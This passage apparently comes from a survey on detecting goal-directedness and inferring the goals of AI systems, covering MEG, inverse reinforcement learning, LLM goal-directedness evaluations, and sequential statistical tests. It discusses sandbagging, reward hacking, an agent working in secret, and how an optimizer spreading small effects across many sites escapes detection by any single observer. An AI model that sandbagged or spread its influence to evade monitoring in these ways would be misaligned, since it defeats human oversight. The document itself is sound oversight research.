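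A robot that always moves right would also score 8.3 nats on this row, because MEG doesn't compare the goal with a mechanical rule. You could tell the two robots apart only by moving the charger.

Third, a system scores zero for any goal it cannot influence. If the robot's moves have no effect on the weather, every policy achieves the same average utility for a goal about the weather. The most random of these policies chooses uniformly among the moves, so using the goal to predict the robot's behaviour is no better than guessing uniformly.

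An observer with a set of recorded trajectories can estimate the score by averaging over them, but the estimate is biased upward because the observer chooses the comparison policy to fit the same record. MacDermott and colleagues, who describe this estimate, call it unbiased, which would be true if the observer had chosen the policy beforehand. A mouse that moves at random and makes only one choice always gets the maximum score of 0.69, because it must have gone either toward the cheese or away from it. Over ten choices, a random mouse would still average about 0.05. The bias disappears in long records, and an observer with a short one could fit the policy to half of the record and score it on the other half.

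### Searching for an unknown goal

Sometimes the observer suspects that a system has a goal but doesn't know what it is. For example, a content recommender might be changing its users' preferences in some unknown direction. The observer can then choose a class of utility functions, calculate the score for each and keep the highest score.

One way to choose the class of utility functions is to name some target variables and include every utility function over them. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three goals: getting it, not getting it, and being indifferent. For a system that takes instructions, the instruction has to be one of the variables. For example, a robot that goes to a different room every day can look aimless to an observer who doesn't know where its owner sent it.

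The observer does not have to look far into the future. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system affects a distant target only through certain earlier variables, its score for those variables is at least as high as its score for the target. An agent steering toward an outcome next week must therefore also seem to be steering toward something tomorrow, provided the observer measures all the variables through which it acts.

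The same result means that MEG can't distinguish ends from means. A mouse that wants cheese scores at least as high for wanting to be on the same square as the cheese. The causal test in *Discovering Agents* can separate these goals.

To calculate the score for a known goal, a program starts with a guess at the *rationality parameter*, which determines how strongly the comparison policy favours better actions. At zero, the policy chooses every action with equal probability, and at very high values it almost always takes the best one. The program works backwards from the last step to find the most random policy for the guessed value, then compares that policy's average utility with the system's. It raises the parameter if the system does better and lowers it if the system does worse, until the two averages match. The search can't get stuck on a wrong value, because the policy's accuracy in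 predicting the system's behaviour has only one peak as the parameter changes.

When the goal is unknown, a small neural network gives each state a utility, and the program adjusts the network and the rationality parameter together. This search can get stuck on a goal that predicts the behaviour better than similar goals do but not best overall, so its score is a lower bound on how well the best goal predicts the behaviour.

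### Noisy policies and easy goals

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the system one square further up than its move would take it. The system gains 10 points for being on the goal square, loses 10 for being on the cliff, and loses 1 for being anywhere else.

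The first experiment added increasing amounts of noise to the moves of a policy that was optimal for these points. The table gives some of the results, in nats.

| Noise level | Score for the environment's own goal | Score for the best goal the search found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the behaviour becomes random. More surprisingly, the environment's own goal scores low at a noise level of 0.1. Its score corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 11 to 1, whereas a policy with no noise scored 37.8 nats for reaching a single goal square.

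A likely reason is that the comparison policies make minor mistakes more often than serious ones. A system with random noise slips as often beside the cliff as anywhere else, which greatly lowers its average utility. The only comparison policy with an equally low average is far more random than the system in ordinary moves, so it predicts those moves badly. A goal that put less weight on the cliff would fit better, which may be why the search found one that scored 26.1. An observer who tested only the official goal could therefore miss a system that was clearly steering toward something.

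In the second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used policies without noise and made the goal easier by enlarging it from one square to four. They found an optimal policy for each size.

| Number of goal squares | Score for the environment's own goal | Score for the best goal the search found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

More policies do well when the goal covers more squares, so doing well is weaker evidence that a system was trying to reach it. The score for the environment's goal falls by more than half as the goal grows from one square to three, then rises slightly at four. The search gives a high score at every size because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and so looks like a policy with a narrower goal, which would be harder to achieve by accident.

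With one goal square, the search should have done at least as well as the environment's own goal if its network could represent that goal. It averaged 34.3 instead of 37.8, so the search can fall short even on a grid of 40 squares.

### What the observer needs

The most serious limitation for an outside observer is that computing the score requires the ability to run other policies in the same environment. MacDermott and colleagues say that observation alone is not enough. A record shows what the system did, but scoring the comparison policies requires knowing what would have happened if it had acted differently. An observer can work this out for the robot from a map of the grid. The owner of the abandoned website has a complete record of the edits but can't replay the past months with different ones to see what they would have achieved.

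The calculation may also be too slow for environments much larger than CliffWorld, and the paper includes only small experiments.

The score depends heavily on which variables the observer measures. If these include the system's own actions, and the class of goals is broad enough, every deterministic system gets the maximum score for the contrived goal of doing what it does. Scoring a language model on the text it writes would therefore reveal little. MEG lets the observer exclude such goals by leaving actions out, whereas Kosoy's measure and the agent mixture of Orseau and colleagues penalize long descriptions. If the observer leaves out the variable that the system is actually steering, however, the score will be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a low score means a lack of evidence for a goal, though the system may still have one.

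Finally, the score covers only the situations that the system encounters. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the environment. The paper suggests that scoring a system under interventions might show which goals still predict its behaviour when conditions change, but leaves this for later work.

### Lack of ability and lack of a goal

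A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time might be only moderately interested in it, or might want it as much as any mouse could but have a poor sense of smell. MEG gives 0.19 nats in both cases.

Arghal and colleagues regard this confusion as one of the basic problems with behavioural tests. They gave their language model a complete map of each grid partly to reduce it. When language models can see only part of a grid, even the most advanced ones tend to backtrack needlessly, and it is hard to tell whether the cause is a weak goal or weak navigation. Comparing the model's moves with its own inaccurate picture of the grid only partly solved the problem. On nearly open grids, 88% of the wrong moves would have been right if that picture were accurate, compared with only 37% on the most maze-like grids. The remaining mistakes could come from poor planning, a weak goal or errors in reconstructing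 the model's picture.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate ability from motivation by measuring ability first. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a system uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

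Suppose an experimenter tests the mouse's sense of smell separately. If the mouse can identify the correct side only 80% of the time, it is doing its best and scores 1. If it can always identify the correct side, it scores (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

The experiments used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Everitt and colleagues tested how well a model could measure by giving it a separate task, estimating the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower by adding errors from that task to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest.

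For example, if random towers average 15 cm and this simulation gives an average of 17 cm, a model whose towers average 16.5 cm scores 0.75. A model that measures less accurately might be able to average only 16 cm, and would score 1 if it did.

In another task, the model already knew the blocks' heights and had to divide them into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it also had to build the towers, with a 20% chance that a random action would replace its chosen one and a 20% chance that a distracting Wikipedia passage would appear. The last task combined all of these, starting with measurement. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each 30 times per task with three, four and five blocks.

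Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor tower without taking any. No model clearly reached a score of 1 on the two tasks that involved measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. *GDM paper*, a forum post about the study, puts these two models above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%. It concludes that the test is already too easy to show whether later models are more goal-directed.

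The scores differed from ordinary performance. No model did the third task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on it because they built towers about as well as they had when building was the whole task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building alone but did no better than the others on the third task, so their scores were lower.

Everitt and colleagues also considered whether the models got worse as the conversation grew longer. They led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, and the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Length alone therefore can't explain the shortfall, except possibly for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell short of what its measuring ability allowed.

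The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar on a persistence test, in which a tower kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up, although the Gemini models didn't fit the pattern. This suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait of each model, at least when stacking blocks.

The method assumes that a system uses its full ability in the separate tests. A mouse that was equally lazy when sniffing and when searching would get a score of 1. The forum post proposes using the score to detect *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on a test). This could work if a model held back only on the larger task, but a model that also held back on the smaller tasks would seem to be doing its best.

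The score also covers only the goal in the instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with taking many measurements. A model that seems to pursue its instructed goal weakly could therefore be pursuing a second goal as well. The method also requires that someone can give the system tests and that the system cooperates, which is a more basic limitation for an observer who has found an unknown system.

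### Mice, stones and black holes

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, argues that no score can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of its examples are variations on MacDermott's mouse.

Rajcic and Søgaard worry that a behavioural definition would count a system as goal-directed when its behaviour is as good as any other only because nothing it could do would help. In one example, a mouse looks for cheese on a grid that has none, so wandering at random works as well as searching. In another, the mouse is replaced by a stone that is imagined to crave cheese, and nothing the stone could do would bring it closer to the cheese.

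MEG already handles both examples, because a system scores zero for a goal it can't influence. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this for the stone but object that zero is also the highest possible score in such cases, so it doesn't prove that the goal is absent. They are right, but this isn't a fault in the score. The mouse may well want cheese, but its failure to get any on a grid without cheese isn't evidence either way.

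Next they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think whether MEG handles this case depends on how the observer models it, since the mouse's choice still affects its path. If the only target is ending up in the black hole, every policy achieves it equally well, so the most random policy is the uniform one. The score is then zero, even if the diagram contains an arrow from the choice to the outcome. If the observer also included the path as a target, the mouse could get a positive score, but for a different goal.

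Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that Everitt and colleagues' method could also handle the stone and the black hole. But MEG is clearer in both cases, because the best possible performance equals random performance and the other method's formula would therefore divide zero by zero.

The example with two mice is harder. Each can see what the other does, and they choose at the same moment. If they are competing for the cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff, and the other has to guess whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each choice depends on the other, and an ordinary causal diagram doesn't allow such cycles. Methods from game theory can handle them, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

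An observer can sometimes avoid the problem by treating the second mouse as part of the first one's environment. This works if the second mouse follows a fixed rule, but not if it changes its strategy whenever the first one does. The difficulty would be serious for anyone scoring several AI agents that adapt to each other.

Rajcic and Søgaard's broadest objection is that goals have no definite level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, only the protein in it, or relief from hunger, and it might want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. MEG gives the same score to any two goals that rank every outcome in the experiment in the same way and to the same degree. Swapping the cheese for another food would settle some of these questions but never all. An observer who only wants to know whether something is steering events can leave most of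 them open, because the mouse would go to the cheese under any of these goals.

### Scores that depend on a frame

Abel and colleagues use the term *reference frame* for the choices that come before any judgement of agency, and they give examples of how changing those choices can change the judgement.

Whether a stick counts as part of the agent when a person uses it depends on the activity. Whether a system is the source of its own movement depends on which variables are in the causal model, as with *Discovering Agents*, even though a bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its movement and a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball doesn't. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count. A policy that responds differently to different inputs seems adaptive, but it is also a fixed rule that always gives the same response to the same input.

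Their argument most relevant to MEG is that an observer needs some principle beyond consistency with behaviour to decide which goals are meaningful. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can seem to have the goal of doing so, and a rock can seem to have the goal of rolling downhill. A utility function that assigns zero to every outcome is consistent with any behaviour.

MEG supplies one such principle, and it handles the last case. If every outcome has the same utility, every policy does equally well and the score is zero. It handles the rock less well. If the observer describes the rock as choosing among four directions at each moment, the rock gets the maximum score, because rolling downhill is the only optimal policy for getting as low as possible. If the observer decides that gravity leaves the rock only one available direction, the score is zero. Optimization power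 has the same problem with the falling stone, since a uniform guess is a baseline that ignores gravity.

MEG's score therefore depends on the frame too. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of frames to future work. Following Dennett, they also mention that an observer might choose a frame by how well it predicts or explains a system's behaviour.

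A measurement can depend on a frame of reference and still be good evidence. A car's speed depends on what it is measured against, but a radar reading relative to the road is good evidence that the driver was speeding. Similarly, someone might dispute the robot's 8.3 nats by rejecting the choice of four available moves or by adding a mechanical rule to the comparison, but they would know exactly what the disagreement was about.

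The choices also needn't be arbitrary. Someone protecting a website, for example, has good reason to choose the site's contents as the target. The observer should still choose the target before looking at the behaviour, because MEG includes no penalty for searching through many targets.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that behavioural scores can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the scores only in suitable settings. They are more doubtful about looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against behavioural scores, because networks with very different weights can behave alike. An observer could tell which task a network had learned by testing it on both.

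The recommended simulations would include many interacting agents, and researchers would look for features such as persistence without assigning goals to any of the agents. This would help with the problem of the two mice, since a simulation could include both. But the researchers would still have to decide what counts as persistence and which variables to look for it in.

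## Inferring which goal a system has

An observer who thinks a system is pursuing a goal may not know which one. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the goal, expressed as a reward function, from the system's behaviour, much as economists infer people's preferences from what they buy. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that maximizes the reward.

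### From behaviour to reward

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) sets out the standard form of the problem, in which only the reward function is unknown. The observer knows the possible states, the available actions and how each action changes the state. The observer also knows the system's policy, or more realistically has a limited number of recorded trajectories, and assumes the policy is optimal.

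Consider a corridor of three cells. At each step the system can move left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. The observer sees that it always moves right. Let a, b and c be the rewards for spending one step in the left, middle and right cells, and let the discount factor be 0.9. Always moving right is optimal if and only if:

b ≤ c and a ≤ 0.1b + 0.9c

The condition on b means the system gains nothing by returning from the right cell to the middle one, and the condition on a means it gains nothing by staying in the left cell.

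Very different goals satisfy both conditions. If c is 1 and a and b are 0, the system's goal is to be in the right cell. If b and c are both 1 and a is 0, its goal is only to be out of the left cell. If all three are 0, it has no goal, but moving right is still optimal because every behaviour is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell use the term *degeneracy* for the fact that so many rewards fit the same behaviour, and they treat it as a key issue for all their algorithms.

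### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Ng and Russell suggest the *maximum-margin* approach, which picks the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones. In one version, the observer calculates how much the system would lose in each state by taking the best alternative action once, adds up the losses, and picks the reward with the largest total. The rewards need a fixed range, since doubling them all would double the total. If they must lie between 0 and 1, this method gives the right cell of the corridor a reward of 1 and the other cells 0.

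The maximum-margin approach assigns a goal to every system, even a falling stone, so it can't help an observer decide whether a system has a goal.

*Bayesian* IRL gives each candidate reward a prior probability and updates it as the system acts. It usually assumes that the system is *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that it takes better actions more often but sometimes makes mistakes:

P(action) is proportional to exp(β × value of the action)

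Here β is the rationality parameter, and the value of an action includes all the discounted reward that can follow it. The table applies both approaches to the corridor. The Bayesian columns assume that β is 2, the three rewards are equally likely beforehand, and the observer has seen one move right from each cell.

| Rewards (left, middle, right) | What the system wants | Total margin | Probability of the three moves | Posterior probability |
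|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | To be in the right cell | 3.42 | 0.69 | 58% |
| 0, 1, 1 | To be out of the left cell | 1.80 | 0.37 | 31% |
| 0, 0, 0 | Nothing | 0 | 0.125 | 11% |

If the observer assumes the system is Boltzmann-rational, the zero reward no longer fits every behavior. A system with zero reward would move at random, so each further move to the right is evidence against that reward. But, like MEG, this method compares goals only with random movement, so the observer would mistake a device that always moves right for a system that wants to be in the right cell.

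*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart et al.) introduced the *maximum-entropy* version. The observer describes each trajectory by a few features, such as the length of a route or the number of turns. Many probability distributions over trajectories would match the average features of the observed ones, and the observer chooses the most random. If actions have deterministic effects, each trajectory's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, which is a weighted sum of its features. The observer chooses the weights that make the observed trajectories most probable.

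Ziebart and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to GPS records of real drivers, on a road network with hundreds of thousands of states and about 20 features. The weights they recovered for these features described which routes drivers preferred. They could also predict a driver's destination from the beginning of a trip, which is close to inferring an unknown system's goal from its early behavior.

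All three versions need a lot of preparation. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) tries to infer an agent's policy by observing its environment. It points out that IRL relies on records that already pair each observation with an action, so IRL works only where it is clear which behaviour belongs to the agent. The owner of the abandoned website has a list of edits, but doesn't know what the editor saw before making each one or what else it could have done.

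### When the system's rationality is also unknown

A chess player who loses every game might be a weak player trying to win or a strong player trying to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the same ambiguity arises for any system. They divide a system into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the system's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy that the two produce together.

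In the corridor, at least three combinations produce the same policy:

| Reading | Reward for the right cell | Planner | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | Earns as much reward as possible | Always moves right |
| Anti-rational | −1 | Earns as little reward as possible | Always moves right |
| Indifferent | 0 | Moves right whatever the reward is | Always moves right |

An observer could watch a system forever without learning which interpretation of its behavior is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and follows the policy.

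Preferring simple hypotheses doesn't solve this problem, though it usually solves similar ones, which tend to depend on treating all hypotheses equally. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a million bits long. Any planner and reward that produce the policy must together take almost a million bits to describe, because running the planner on the reward gives the policy. The indifferent reading takes only the million-bit program and a short instruction to ignore the reward, so no other reading can be much shorter.

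The anti-rational reading also has a short description, because it differs from the rational reading by only two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner. An observer who prefers short descriptions therefore has almost no reason to choose between a goal and its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reading most people would accept is considerably longer than these, because it would have to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include such differences. People also disagree about what is rational, so a reading that matches one person's judgement contains information that isn't in the behaviour.

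The conjecture is less convincing for simple artificial agents. If a robot runs a short planning program with the charger as its goal, that program and goal may well be the shortest description of its behaviour across all possible maps.

### Whether there is a goal at all

The anti-rational reading matters a great deal to someone who wants to help the system. An AI that took all of people's choices for mistakes would do great harm by giving them the opposite of what they wanted. The reading matters much less for detection, because both it and the rational reading predict that the system will end up in the right cell and will return there if someone moves it. An observer can therefore know what the system is steering toward without knowing whether it "wants" to get there.

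The indifferent reading, "move right whatever the reward is", is a more serious problem because it describes a device and mentions no goal. Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore applies to whether the system has a goal as well as to which goal it has. The comparison of agents with devices by Orseau and colleagues has the same difficulty when every program counts as a device.

If the right cell contains a charger, moving the charger can rule out the rule "always move right", as it could for the robot on the grid. Someone could still defend the indifferent reading by changing the rule to "move toward the charger, whatever the reward is". But after enough such changes, the rule would describe a target and a way of reaching it under many conditions, which is what most people mean by a goal. The theorem shows that behaviour can't determine whether to put the target in the reward or the planner,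 but an observer might still find that every short description of the behaviour has to mention the target.

### Assumptions about rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add assumptions about what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

Knowing how an AI system was produced can justify an assumption about how its behaviour relates to its goal. For example, training that rewards success is unlikely to produce a planner that reliably achieves the opposite of its goal. Most research on inverse reinforcement learning assumes optimal behaviour, Boltzmann rationality, or a policy that gives up some reward to be as random as possible. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate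 the last with a traveller who takes a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with several connections, because missing a connection would set them back a lot.

They then work out exactly what behaviour can reveal under each assumption. If the system is Boltzmann-rational or makes the same kind of trade-off as the traveller, its policy determines its reward, except for two changes to the reward that make no difference in that environment.

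*Potential shaping* adds reward when the system enters a state and subtracts it again when the system leaves. In the corridor, a bonus of 0.9 for entering the middle cell cancels a penalty of 1 for leaving it on the next step, because discounting reduces the later penalty to 0.9. The other change, *S′-redistribution*, moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. If a slippery move is equally likely to end in either of two cells, rewards of 1 and 1 are equivalent to rewards of 2 and 0.

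Neither change affects which of two policies is better. An observer who knows the system's full policy, and is right about how it makes mistakes, can therefore correctly rank every policy in that environment by the system's true reward. If the system is perfectly optimal, the observer can learn which policies are best but usually not how the others rank. Mistakes are informative because a Boltzmann-rational system makes mistakes that lose little reward more often than mistakes that lose a lot.

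But the assumption must be close to the truth. Skalse and Abate find that an observer who assumes optimal behaviour has no room for error. One who assumes Boltzmann rationality can still rank all policies correctly if β is the only thing they get wrong. If the observer only needs to know which policies are best, assuming Boltzmann rationality works for any system that tries every action occasionally and takes the best actions most often. In all these cases, even a small error about the discount factor or the effects of actions can make the recovered reward badly wrong.

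### Watching the system in several environments

Observing the system in a different environment can distinguish between some of the rewards that fit its earlier behavior. Suppose the experimenter changes the middle cell of the corridor so that moving left keeps the system there, while moving right takes it to the right or left cell with equal probability. From the middle cell, a system whose goal is to reach the right cell will move right, while one whose only goal is to be out of the left cell will move left and stay in the middle.

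Without such observations, predictions about a new environment can fail completely. Multiplying the bonus and charge for the middle cell by 1,000 gives a bonus of 900 for entering and a charge of 1,000 for leaving. These still cancel when the discount factor is 0.9, so this reward fits the behaviour perfectly. With a discount factor of 0.8, however, the charge counts for only 800, and each visit to the middle cell seems to add 100. An observer who used this reward to predict a system with that discount factor would expect it to go in and out of the middle cell forever. Skalse and Abate prove that after almost any change to the discount factor or the effects of actions, however small, some of the rewards that fitted the old behaviour are as wrong as a reward can be.

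*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that a reward inferred from a system's behavior will carry over to new environments if the observed environments differ enough in what the actions do. The condition is that their transition matrices, which list the probability of each next state, are linearly independent. The result holds even if the observer hasn't fully identified the reward.

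Observing a system in more environments doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. In every environment, a system that tries to minimize the negative of a reward function behaves exactly like one that tries to maximize the original function, so the observer still needs an assumption about the system's rationality.

### Recovering the goals of language models

Researchers have tested inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on language models by training a model toward a known goal and then trying to recover that goal from its outputs. They trained the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people, or a program standing in for them, rate highly.

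In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues used two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. A toxicity classifier provided the true reward, which was higher for less toxic text. To recover it, they used a maximum-margin method to search for a reward that scored harmless text higher than toxic text. They kept the language model fixed and trained only a single layer on top of it.

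The recovered rewards correctly classified 84.2% of 500 unseen sentences as toxic or harmless for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. When the original RLHF had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model was about 50%, no better than guessing, since the test set had equal numbers of toxic and harmless sentences.

These figures are weaker evidence of the models' goals than they seem. The researchers trained on 750 toxic and 750 harmless sentences from a labelled dataset, treating them as perfect demonstrations. A method trained on labelled examples of toxic text should be able to recognize more of it, whatever the language model's goal.

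Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to retrain models. The smaller model's probability of producing toxic text was 12.4% before RLHF, 6.7% after RLHF, and 6.2% after training on the recovered reward. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The smaller model's result is better evidence because RLHF hardly changed the larger model, so almost any weak reward might have had the same effect on it.

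The ambiguity of IRL also appeared in practice. The method produced 60 reward functions, one after each training pass. Eight of them classified sentences about equally well, although some mainly penalized toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), a group that includes several of the same researchers, addressed this with a Bayesian method in *The Alignment Auditor*. They tested models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they compared a continuation from the original model with one from a version trained to be less toxic. They then inferred a probability distribution over rewards that would explain why the trained model's continuation was better. They did this in five rounds, starting each from the previous round's result.

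They also tried to recover a reward for helpfulness, which is harder to define than toxicity. Given a pair of answers, the recovered reward scored the trained model's answer higher 72.5% of the time for a model with 1 billion parameters and 72.9% for one with 8 billion. This is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but more than a quarter of the predictions were wrong.

The distribution over rewards narrowed in each round, which Bou and colleagues take as evidence that the ambiguity was shrinking. But such distributions usually narrow as data accumulates, even if none of the candidate rewards is right. Their retraining test is more persuasive. When they trained the original model on the reward from the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by producing nonsense such as "Edit.And....". Training on rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much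 as training on the true reward did. A reward can therefore seem to explain one model's behaviour and still turn out to be wrong when another model is trained on it.

The method's uncertainty about the reward increased the more a text differed from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. An auditor could use this uncertainty to identify cases where the inferred goal shouldn't be trusted.

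In both studies, the researchers knew there was a goal, chose examples relevant to it, and had a version of the model from before the training. An outside observer would seldom have any of these advantages. The experiments also covered short pieces of text, not long sequences of actions. Arghal and colleagues think the assumptions of IRL are unlikely to hold for language model agents, which is partly why they examined their model's internal activity instead.

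Other researchers are extending the method. *IR³* (2026) uses IRL to detect reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. *rePIRL* (2026) recovers a reward for each token of an expert model's reasoning. Developers can combine these rewards with others in further training.

In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use language models to infer an expert's goal from its behavior. The models write candidate reward functions as computer code, and an evolutionary search improves the ones that best explain the expert's trajectories. The method worked on simulated robots, grid worlds and tasks on an Android phone. It could suit an observer looking for an unknown goal, because a person can read the code and would notice if it merely listed what the system did. The code's length would also give a rough measure of how contrived the goal was.

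### What competence reveals about a system's beliefs

IRL usually assumes that the system knows how its environment works. Someone who knows the system's goals can instead infer its beliefs from its behaviour. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that any agent that is capable enough across a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and gives an algorithm for recovering that model.

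Suppose a robot follows instructions well, and an observer wants to know how slippery the robot expects a floor to be. The observer tells the robot that it will have to try to move forward 100 times, and that it must first choose a red or a blue light. Red wins if at most 60 attempts succeed; otherwise blue wins. A robot that expects each attempt to succeed with probability 0.75 will choose blue. If the observer repeats the offer with higher thresholds, the robot will switch to red at 75, which reveals its estimate without the observer looking inside it. Enough questions like this would reveal what the robot expects every action to do in every state.

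A system that succeeds at many unrelated goals must be able to predict what its actions will do, and it could use those predictions to pursue goals that nobody has tested. A narrow system such as a thermostat pursues a single goal and needs no model of the room. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to behaviour that involves chance. However, the algorithm requires the observer to give the system goals, and an agent working in secret is unlikely to accept any.

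Mistaken beliefs can also mislead an observer about a system's goal. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that differences between an agent's model of the world and the real environment strictly limit what anyone can infer about its goals. In the corridor, suppose the charger is in the left cell but the system believes it is in the right one. The system moves right at every step, and an observer who assumes it knows where the charger is will conclude that the system wants to avoid the charger.

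## Testing records of outcomes for one suspected goal

An observer who already suspects a particular goal can learn a lot from just a record of outcomes and a calibrated baseline, without having to infer the goal from behaviour. A calibrated baseline is one whose predictions have proved accurate in cases without an optimizer. The observer checks whether outcomes depart from the baseline where that would serve the suspected goal and match it everywhere else.

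Duggan and Levitt, in *Winning Isn't Everything* (2002), trace this kind of test back to 1846, when Quetelet studied the heights of Frenchmen measured for conscription. The heights followed a normal distribution, except that too many men measured less than the army's minimum of 1.57 metres and too few measured between 1.57 and 1.597 metres. A badly marked measuring rod could have distorted heights anywhere on the scale, but a man who wanted to avoid the army gained only if his recorded height moved from just above the minimum to just below it.

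### How many observations the test needs

Let p be the probability of the suspected outcome on each trial under the baseline, and q its probability if an optimizer is pushing for it. Each time the outcome occurs, the observer multiplies the likelihood ratio by q ÷ p. Each time it doesn't, the observer multiplies by (1 − q) ÷ (1 − p). If the optimizer is present, the logarithm of the ratio therefore grows by this average amount per trial, in nats:

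evidence per trial = q ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

The observer must also decide how high the ratio has to go before raising an alarm. Without an optimizer, the ratio has an average value of exactly 1, however many trials there are. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can reach a million at most one time in a million, because otherwise its average would be higher. An observer who can accept a false alarm rate of a should therefore wait for a ratio of 1 ÷ a. The false alarm rate stays within this limit even if the observer checks after every trial and stops as soon as the ratio is high enough. The number of trials is then roughly:

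trials needed = ln(1 ÷ a) ÷ evidence per trial

*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) proves that no test can use fewer trials on average if it keeps to the same false alarm rate and is certain to detect the optimizer eventually.

Suppose an optimizer raises the probability of an outcome from 0.5 to 0.6. Each trial then gives, on average, 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or about 0.020 nats of evidence. A false alarm rate of one in a million requires 13.8 nats, so the observer needs nearly 700 trials. The table gives the number of trials for other shifts at the same false alarm rate.

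| Shift in probability | Evidence per trial (nats) | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.131 | 106 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.0201 | 686 |
| 0.5 to 0.55 | 0.0050 | 2,800 |
| 0.5 to 0.51 | 0.0002 | 69,000 |

Halving a small shift roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to detect it. An optimizer that spreads small effects over many places is therefore very hard to detect from the records of any one place. Suppose an optimizer shifts the probability of 69 outcomes from 0.5 to 0.51 on each of 1,000 websites. The owner of one site would typically get a likelihood ratio of about 1.014, which is practically no evidence. Someone with the records of all 1,000 sites would typically get a likelihood ratio of about a million to one.

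Pooling the records works only if the observer knows which sites to include and which outcome the optimizer would favor at each. If the optimizer were active at only 100 of the 1,000 sites, and the observer didn't know which, the average shift would be a tenth as large and the pooled test would need about 100 times as many trials. Not knowing the goal adds fewer trials, provided the true goal is among those tested. An observer who tested 1,000 possible goals would have to require a ratio 1,000 times higher to keep the same false alarm rate, which takes about 340 extra trials in the example of a shift from 0.5 to 0.6.

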